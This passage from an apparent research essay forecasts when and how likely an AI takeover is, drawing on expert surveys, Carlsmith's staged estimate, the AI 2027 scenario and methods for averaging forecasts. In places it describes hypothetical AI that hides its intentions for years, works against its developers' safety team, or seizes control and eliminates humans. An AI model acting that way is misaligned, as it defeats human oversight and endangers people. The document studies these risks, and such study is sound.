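| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 1.3% | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| All | 2.7% | 12% | 12% | 50% |

The 22.2 percent is a probability, not the fraction of modern history that AI would get through in a decade. Freitas-Groff thinks it very unlikely that ten years of AI computation would complete only part of the industrial revolution. His ten-year result is therefore about an 11 percent chance that AI gains its full eventual share and an 89 percent chance that it gains nothing.

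Both clocks are doubtful. The biological clock assumes that AI would start as slowly as the first humans, who had no cities, factories or telephones to take over. Cortés took the Aztec capital in two years, with an ordinary human brain and an existing society to exploit. The computational clock leaves out work that faster thinking doesn't speed up. Suppose a takeover would take humans twenty years, fifteen for planning and five for construction. An AI that plans a hundred times faster would still need just over five years, and one that plans a thousand times faster would save only a few more weeks. Averaging the two clocks doesn't fix these problems, but it does show that most of the estimated ten-year risk comes from assuming that historical change can happen at the speed of computers.

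### Eighteen months

The argument for a short delay is that AI could do much of the work that used to take people decades. Forethought's researchers describe two ways this could happen. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems write better algorithms for existing chips, and the improved systems then do the next round of research faster. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots build more robots, factories and chips, which speeds up physical production too.

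The software explosion requires that doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Otherwise each improvement takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before, any number of doublings will take less than thirty months in total. In practice something else, such as the supply of chips, would become the limit before then. The industrial explosion would probably start more slowly, because people would still have to build the first factories.

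The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used an 18-month takeoff in a worked example in 2026. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it measures takeoff from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if regulators cap the risk that each company may run. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and gives these numbers only "for the sake of example".

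In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent total risk into a model of AI research. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of takeoff. The first half of AI progress during takeoff takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger, which includes loss of control and other catastrophic failures, comes in the second half. The average risk is about 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and 29 percent a month for the last three, so people who judged the danger by the first year would badly underestimate it.

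Gan also reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts of takeoff length have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Forecasters who expect takeoff to last about a year therefore still give a one in ten chance that it lasts several years or more.

The delay before a takeover starts when AI becomes capable of taking control, so it can differ from the length of takeoff. If AI reaches that point in month 16 and takes control in month 18, the delay is two months. If it reaches that point in month 18 but needs ten years to gain access to enough factories and weapons, the delay is ten years. The worked example doesn't separate these cases, because it includes the chance of takeover but not when during takeoff AI becomes capable of it.

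### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They divide this process into three stages, which a review on the law site Jotwell illustrates with an example: developers invent a better language model, someone turns it into a tool for legal research, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use it. On this account, most progress in generative AI so far has been in the invention stage, and widespread adoption is still far off.

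Narayanan also argues in his slides that slow adoption limits how fast AI can improve. He thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn from being used, a process that took decades for self-driving cars. If that is right, a software explosion inside a laboratory would soon run short of the experience it needed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the slow view, also raises the possibility that AGI can't be developed in isolation from the real world. Such a limit would delay both the arrival of capable AI and its spread, so a forecaster who added the same decades to each would be counting them twice.

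*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't establish that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies. This is fair, because AI could spread slowly at first whether or not it went on to follow the pattern of electricity. Sarma and colleagues report a similar reply from people who expect rapid change, who argue that today's small productivity gains are no evidence about AI after AGI, because those later systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

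The reply works best for delays caused by a shortage of skilled people. An AI that can install itself, train the staff and protect the network removes most of a small firm's reasons for putting off buying it. But it can't make a court settle a liability question or build a power station immediately. Sarma and colleagues also mention organised opposition, including campaigns to pause AI development, which could grow as AI becomes more disruptive.

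Governments could lengthen the delay deliberately. The AI Futures Project has proposed letting companies use an AI for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. A country acting alone would gain only limited time. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that stops completely, because the rival has less to copy as the gap closes.

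### Scott Alexander's estimates

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander separately estimates several delays that forecasters often treat as one. He measures each delay from the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which is his definition of AGI.

| What happens next | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
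| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs (the "diffusion gap") | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is clearly better than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans pass the point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He bases his estimate of the diffusion gap on the personal computer, which he thinks took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He guesses ten years for AI because it has spread faster so far. Nearly all the probability he gives to a longer gap comes from regulation, though he notes that regulation held back the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

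His median estimate is four years for AI that surpasses human geniuses and ten years for diffusion. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI arrives while firms are still adopting human-level AI. Steam engines also improved as they spread, but they could never manage their own adoption, as superhuman AI might.

Alexander calls his estimate for the point of no return a "hand-wavey" combination of the others. It implies a hazard rate that falls over time: about 9 percent a year for the first three years, 6 percent a year until the tenth, and under 2 percent a year after that. A falling hazard makes sense if he doesn't know whether he lives in a fast world or a slow one, because each year without the loss of control makes the slow world more likely.

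His ten-year median needs two corrections before it can be used as the delay before a takeover. The ten years start from AI that can do most office work, which may not yet be able to take control, so part of that time may be development time. They end when humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, whether or not any AI wants to. He estimates a 20 percent chance that, with companies' current safety efforts, the first AIs to pass that point would want to eliminate humans.

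### Diffusion and control

Alexander gives the diffusion gap and the point of no return the same odds for the first ten years, but control and economic change don't have to come at the same time. Like Kokotajlo, he thinks very persuasive AI could take people past the point of no return before AI has spread widely. Similarly, the Spaniards replaced Mexico's rulers long before they controlled most daily decisions there.

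Many of the obstacles that slow adoption would do little to slow a seizure of power. A hospital legally has to wait for approval before it uses a new system, but an AI system trying to take control wouldn't wait for permission, and it wouldn't need customers, insurance or a profit.

Control might also take longer, for equally good reasons. People can let AI do most of their work and still keep command of the police, the army and the power supply. Alexander expects them to be very slow to give AI control of dangerous systems. He thinks they will start with small subsystems and wait until the errors have been fixed. An AI that depends on humans to make its chips and run its power stations would also have a reason not to remove them until robots could do that work. The timing of that kind of takeover depends more on the speed of an industrial explosion than on the speed of a software one.

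The delay may also depend on when the AI system chooses to act. A patient system might behave well for years after it became capable of taking control and act only when nobody could stop it. The delay would be long, but people would benefit little because they wouldn't know it had begun. Alexander points out that most AI systems should expect their developers to replace them before the point of no return, so a system that wanted to cause harm might do better to act early, even with poor odds. He gives a 50 percent chance that, before that point, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If that happened, governments would have time to lengthen the delay and a strong reason to do so.

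## What surveys, forecasters and models say now

Many people have published a date for AGI or a probability of an AI disaster, but few have given both a probability and a deadline for AI gaining control. Their estimates range from about 5 percent by 2070 to about 35 percent within ten years. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, and some from who chose to answer them.

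### National security professionals

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked 111 people who work on American national security how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.

Half of the survey's respondents gave a probability of 33 percent or more that, within ten years, AI would operate beyond human control with no way to regain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a web page that summarises the survey, misreports this as 33 percent of respondents expecting that outcome. The result doesn't show how many respondents thought it more likely than not.

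The phrase "with no way to regain it" also brings the event much closer to a takeover. In the full report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event only as AI operating outside human control. By that description, an agent that escaped from a test might count even if people regained control after a week.

Other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of something milder than a takeover, or at least something people would survive. Most put the chance of extinction from AI within fifty years below 1 percent. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050.

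If the risk were the same every year, a 33 percent chance over ten years would mean a hazard rate of about 4 percent a year. But the median respondent didn't expect AGI until 2032. If AI could escape human control only after that, the same 33 percent would be spread over roughly four years, at nearly 10 percent a year.

The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and their recommendations, and paid participants $150 each. Nearly all of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so people who think AI is important were probably more likely to take part. Not all of them were practised forecasters, and 19 gave dates in the wrong order when the institute asked for early, middle and late dates for advanced AI. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI published its account of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect any alarm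 that the account caused.

### AI researchers and safety leaders

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, which questioned researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10 percent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents.

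The surveyed researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18 percent because a minority gave very high figures. The question had no deadline, so the answers don't provide a date. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042, and their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

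Portfolio notes that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Nobody knows whether the 90 percent who didn't reply were less worried than those who did.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. They gave AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, an even chance of arriving by 2033.

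People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks of humans losing control, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Even in this group, differences in AGI dates account for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation).

Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. Another put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

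The summit attracted people who already thought these risks were worth devoting their careers to. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, then gave them memos promoting those views before asking for their opinions. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25 percent figure is the opinion of a small community and shouldn't be treated as the view of AI experts in general.

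In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a one in four chance of causing human extinction within the next 300 years. Together, these figures give about a 9 percent chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction, so quoting the 35 percent as Shlegeris's estimate of extinction would overstate it about fourfold.

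Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, who disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

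In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30 percent found it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This figure can't be used in a forecast, because one person may call a 5 percent chance very plausible and another may require 60 percent. It also refers to a major risk, which people might avoid.

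### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions. It chose the experts instead of taking whoever answered an open invitation, but they still had to be willing to make forecasts every month.

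The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI comes from its panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The date assumes that most of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 percent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

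None of the main questions in the ninth round, held in May and June, was about loss of control. The closest was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities for two possible rates of AI progress before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

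| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so combining them into a single forecast requires weighting each scenario by how likely it is. For example, a forecaster who thought rapid progress was 25 percent likely and slow progress 75 percent likely would get a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

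The chance of a takeover could be higher or lower than this, since a takeover needn't kill anyone and a catastrophe needn't put AI in charge. The panel also considered whether people might lose power to other people. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest economies now under democratic rule would become authoritarian by 2040.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they saw a one in five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This isn't an estimate of takeover, because an AI could have such capabilities while people still decided how to use them.

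### Carlsmith's six stages

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith published an estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from an AI takeover by 2070. He divided the path to catastrophe into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier stages | Probability of reaching this stage |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
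| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His estimate for the fifth stage, the one closest to a takeover, was about 5 percent by 2070. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

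Carlsmith's method makes it easy to see where someone disagrees with him, but the result is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the first five were each 10 percentage points higher, the chance of permanent disempowerment would rise from 5.4 to 12.7 percent. He also made the estimate in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the first stage seemed much less certain, so it is now mainly useful as a record of what a careful person thought then.

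### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that lays out almost month by month what might happen. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez describes it as a path to AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030.

In March 2027, a fictional company finishes training an AI that programs better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it. By that autumn, a successor is doing a year's worth of research every week. The company's safety team finds evidence that this successor is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings, one in which the committee slows down and one in which it carries on and AI eventually takes over and wipes out humanity.

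In the ending with a takeover, the takeover could arguably be dated to either 2027 or 2030. AI's victory becomes obvious in 2030, but the committee's decision in 2027 may be people's last good chance to prevent it. Kokotajlo himself has argued for dating a takeover to the point of no return, which would favour 2027.

The scenario's dates weren't firm predictions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195. For his colleague Eli Lifland, those percentiles were 2028 and 2165. Both therefore gave a 10% chance that superintelligence wouldn't arrive for well over a century.

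The group's update for the second quarter of 2026 moved its dates slightly earlier. It focuses on the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The preferred method starts with how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo thinks programmers with AI work about twice as fast as they would without it, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean the automated coder had arrived. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

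log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from the summer of 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the wait is about 33 months, which gives the spring of 2029. That speedup is the top of the range METR measured in a study it thought was biased downwards.

The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete. To his surprise, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement seems to justify less confidence than he gained, because all three methods use the same underlying model and he chose the inputs for each. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its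 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

The members also compared events with their scenario and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed they had described. At 75 percent, they would expect an automated coder in mid-2027. If the whole scenario ran at that speed from its publication, the takeover would move from 2030 to about 2032. But the time AI needs to gain control may have little to do with the speed of programming, so there is no strong reason to lengthen it by the same proportion as the time to an automated coder.

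The update's dates also explicitly assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out any time governments might gain by slowing it down. A forecaster who estimates a takeover date by adding a delay to these dates still has to allow for regulation, deliberate pauses and wars.

### The questions side by side

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
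|---|---|---|---|
| 111 US national security professionals, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% (median) |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risks, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid (medians) |
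| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% |
| *AI 2027*, one of two endings | AI takeover | 2030 | No probability |

The first two rows show why the numbers shouldn't be compared directly. The people at the summit, who mostly work on existential risks, gave a lower probability for the rest of the century than the security professionals gave for ten years, even though a longer deadline can't make the same event less likely. It seems more likely that the security professionals were counting losses of control that people could reverse than that they were more pessimistic.

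### Do forecasters use history?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the panelists based their written explanations mostly on how AI might cause harm and how people might respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of the population. Others thought AI would soon be part of almost every possible catastrophe.

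The forecasters used the past more directly when predicting regulation. Those who expected governments to wait before blocking the release of an AI system argued that governments typically regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. This argument resembles a base rate, although the summary gives no count of past cases.

In the eighth round, the institute asked panellists to compare AI with earlier transformations on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that AI's effect in 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, 24 percent to agriculture's and 11 percent to the rise of humans. They had raised their average rating slightly since 2025. The experts were judging which historical class AI belonged in, so these percentages don't measure how often members of that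 class took control of anything.

At the summit, one respondent reasoned that competition between companies and countries would lead them to build superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would control something so much more capable. The AI Futures Project extrapolates recent measurements of AI. None of these arguments depends much on how often conquests, coups or new species displaced whoever was in charge. Some people may have considered such cases without writing them down, so we can't tell from published explanations how much history influenced the numbers.

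### The record so far

AI researchers' forecasts have moved earlier in successive AI Impacts surveys. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The respondents differed each time, but a shift of 19 years over eight years suggests that early respondents gave too little weight to the possibility of rapid progress.

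In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the median year-end forecast.

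*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, describing somewhat faster progress than has occurred, so a forecaster can't correct for past errors simply by making everyone's date earlier.

A longer test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were equally accurate overall. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

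The groups were equally accurate on short-term questions but still disagreed on long-term ones. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Individual answers varied far more, from about one in a million to 37 percent, even excluding the highest and lowest 5 percent and the seven people who answered zero.

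Nobody has a track record of predicting takeover, and success on other questions may not transfer. A forecaster can predict test scores well by extending a trend, but there is no such trend for takeover. The panel's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Those forecasts could soon provide evidence about whether the panel can predict accidents, but not necessarily takeover, since people can have many accidents with AI and still be able to switch it off.

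## Combining the estimates, and why reference classes disagree

A forecaster can use a single formula to combine dates for AGI, a range for the delay between AGI and a takeover, and the chance that AGI ever leads to a takeover. That chance is the hardest of the three to justify, because different historical cases lead to very different estimates and people disagree about whether any of them should count.

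### Adding up the years

Let q be the chance that AGI ever leads to an AI takeover. The chance of a takeover by year t is then

q × Σ (chance that AGI arrives in year s × chance that the delay is at most t − s),

where Σ means adding up the results for every year s up to t.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2030, 40 percent in 2040 and 30 percent in 2060. The delay is equally likely to be 5 or 25 years, and q is 20 percent. A takeover can happen by 2050 only if AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040 and the delay is 5 years, so the chance is

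20% × (30% × ½ + 40% × ½ + 30% × 0) = 7%.

By 2055, the longer delay after a 2030 arrival has also ended, and the chance reaches 10 percent, half of q.

If the delay is fixed, the chance of takeover reaches half of q exactly that many years after the chance of AGI reaches 50%. The table applies this to two AGI dates from the surveys, one from attendees at the 2026 summit on existential risks and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

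| Source of the AGI date | Even chance of AGI by | Half of q, two-year delay | Half of q, thirty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 2033 | 2035 | 2063 |
| Expert panel, assuming AGI before 2100 | 2050 | 2052 | 2080 |
| Expert panel, without that assumption | about 2057 | about 2059 | about 2087 |

Without the panel's assumption, the chance of takeover by 2052 with a two-year delay is 40 percent of q, not 50 percent.

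The delay between AGI and a takeover can affect the estimated takeover date more than the AGI date does, though people argue much more about when AGI will arrive. Changing the delay from two years to thirty moves the estimate by 28 years. Replacing the summit's AGI date with the panel's moves it by 17 years, or 24 without the panel's assumption.

The delay in this formula starts when AGI arrives, not when AI becomes capable of taking control. If that capability comes five years after AGI, the forecaster has to add those five years to the delay. If it comes before AGI, as in Kokotajlo's example of persuasion tools, the delay can be negative, and the sum has to include years after t.

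The formula can also reveal inconsistent estimates. Shlegeris gives a 35 percent chance of AI takeover within ten years, but the panel's dates imply less than a 20 percent chance of AGI by then. The two figures are consistent only if AI could take over before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI. With the summit's dates and a two-year delay, Shlegeris's figure requires a q of just under 70 percent.

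### If the danger depends on the date

Multiplying the whole sum by one value of q assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. That assumption is doubtful if, as Freitas-Groff suggests, people are better able to prevent distant risks. A forecaster who agrees can move q inside the sum and give it a different value for each arrival year.

In the illustration above, suppose q is 30 percent for AGI in 2030, 20 percent for 2040 and 10 percent for 2060. The chance that a takeover ever happens is still 20 percent, but the chance by 2050 rises from 7 to 8.5 percent and the chance by 2055 rises from 10 to 13 percent, because more of the risk now falls in the early years.

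The danger could also increase with time, because AGI that arrives in 2060 might have more robots, automated weapons and computer-controlled power stations to use. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk of losing control, but the correlation was weak. It also doesn't show how any one person thinks the risk would change with the date AGI arrives.

The delay probably affects q too, because a longer delay gives people more time to notice that something is wrong and change course. A forecaster who lengthens the delay from two years to thirty without lowering q is probably overestimating the chance of takeover, unless the AI hides its intentions for most of those years.

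### Two averages of the same estimates

To get a value for q from history, a forecaster has to pool the results from different reference classes. Freitas-Groff averages his estimates of the chance of human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI, and gets 3.75 percent with a weighted arithmetic mean but 0.03 percent, less than a hundredth as large, with a weighted geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of estimates. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean using odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With two estimates, this means multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.01 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent, while the geometric mean is 0.33 percent.

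Freitas-Groff gives most weight to newly capable species, followed by known extinction risks such as asteroids. These two classes alone produce most of the difference, as the table shows. For simplicity, the last column gives them equal weight.

| Kind of mean | Newly capable species | Known extinction risks | Both, pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6.69% | 0.0054% | 3.3% |
| Geometric | 0.52% | 0.00037% | 0.014% |

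The difference builds up twice, because he takes a mean of the estimates within each class and then a mean of the classes.

Geometric means are very sensitive to tiny estimates. If nine estimates are 5 percent and a tenth is one in a billion, the geometric mean is about 0.8 percent. If the tenth is one in a trillion, it falls to about 0.4 percent, although no evidence could show which of the two tiny estimates was right. The arithmetic mean is 4.5 percent in both cases.

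A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next-lowest estimate. His geometric mean for AI systems to date is 0.14 percent, higher than the arithmetic mean of 0.07 percent. For probabilities this small, that can't happen if both means use the same figures and weights, so the replacement of zeros may explain it.

His results for AI's share of resources have a more serious problem. The geometric mean is 0.8 percent after ten years, 26 percent after fifty years and 3.3 percent eventually. But the eventual share is at least as high as the fifty-year share in every class, so with the same weights the pooled share can't fall from 26 to 3.3 percent. The fifty-year figure is probably a mistake, and the correct one is probably between about 1 and 3 percent. His headline range for the mean share, 16 to 26 percent, uses the 26 percent figure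 as its upper end.

### Which average to use

The weighted arithmetic mean is the right way to combine the estimates if exactly one reference class is correct and each weight is the probability that its class is the correct one. If the species class, which gives 6.69 percent, has a 50 percent chance of being correct, the overall risk is at least 3.3 percent, however low the other classes' estimates are.

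The geometric mean is a better choice when several people estimate the same quantity and each is wrong by some factor, such as when one is ten times too high and another ten times too low. It also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, and then both learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 25 percent whether they pool before or after updating. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 37 percent if they pool first and 31 percent if they pool afterwards.

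In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when a forecast depends on several conditional probabilities that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6 percent, but the essay puts more emphasis on the finding that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. One reader thought the essay was far too confident that the geometric mean was the correct choice. Bates replied that it was a sound default in this case but that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

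Anyone who has to act on the risk needs the simple mean. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that we live in one where it is 30 percent. We probably live in the safer world, but the chance of catastrophe is still

90% × 0.1% + 10% × 30% = 3.1%.

The weighted geometric mean of the odds gives only 0.18 percent.

Freitas-Groff's classes look more like competing ways to make the forecast than noisy measurements of one number, so the arithmetic mean seems better for them. But more than one class could be partly right, since AI might spread like an invention and compete like a new species. In the discussion of Muehlhauser (2013), *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a reader cites Monteith and colleagues (2011), who tested statistical methods that combine several models. The standard Bayesian method, which assumes that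 only one model is correct, did worse than a version that allowed for mixtures of models.

No method of averaging can correct for poorly chosen reference classes. If AI resembles neither mammals nor asteroids, both 3.75 and 0.03 percent are averages of irrelevant figures.

### The reference class problem

We can classify an event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers noticed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, and Hájek describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*.

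*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, gives the example of predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Men in North Korea have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim also belongs to the class of dictators, and to the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme. That last class seems the most relevant, but Kim is its only member. As a class gets narrower, its members resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them to count.

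People usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of the same problem, including the view that probability is a degree of belief. A person can believe in a 10 percent chance of takeover without mentioning any class, but if that belief is supposed to reflect evidence, they still have to decide which past cases count as evidence, and how much. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

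The problem also affects routine predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* discusses the worry that in insurance, medicine and criminal justice, equally defensible statistical models will lead to arbitrary decisions about large numbers of people. An insurer can at least compare its predictions with thousands of later accidents and drop a classification that predicts badly, but a takeover forecaster has no later cases to check.

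### Does AI have a usable class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) place forecasting problems on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to future ones. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by about 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, says that a Greek exit from the euro could belong to the class of failed negotiations, of countries leaving international agreements or of forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction caused by AI much harder still, and conclude that it has no reference class.

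Another way to justify a probability is to deduce it from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

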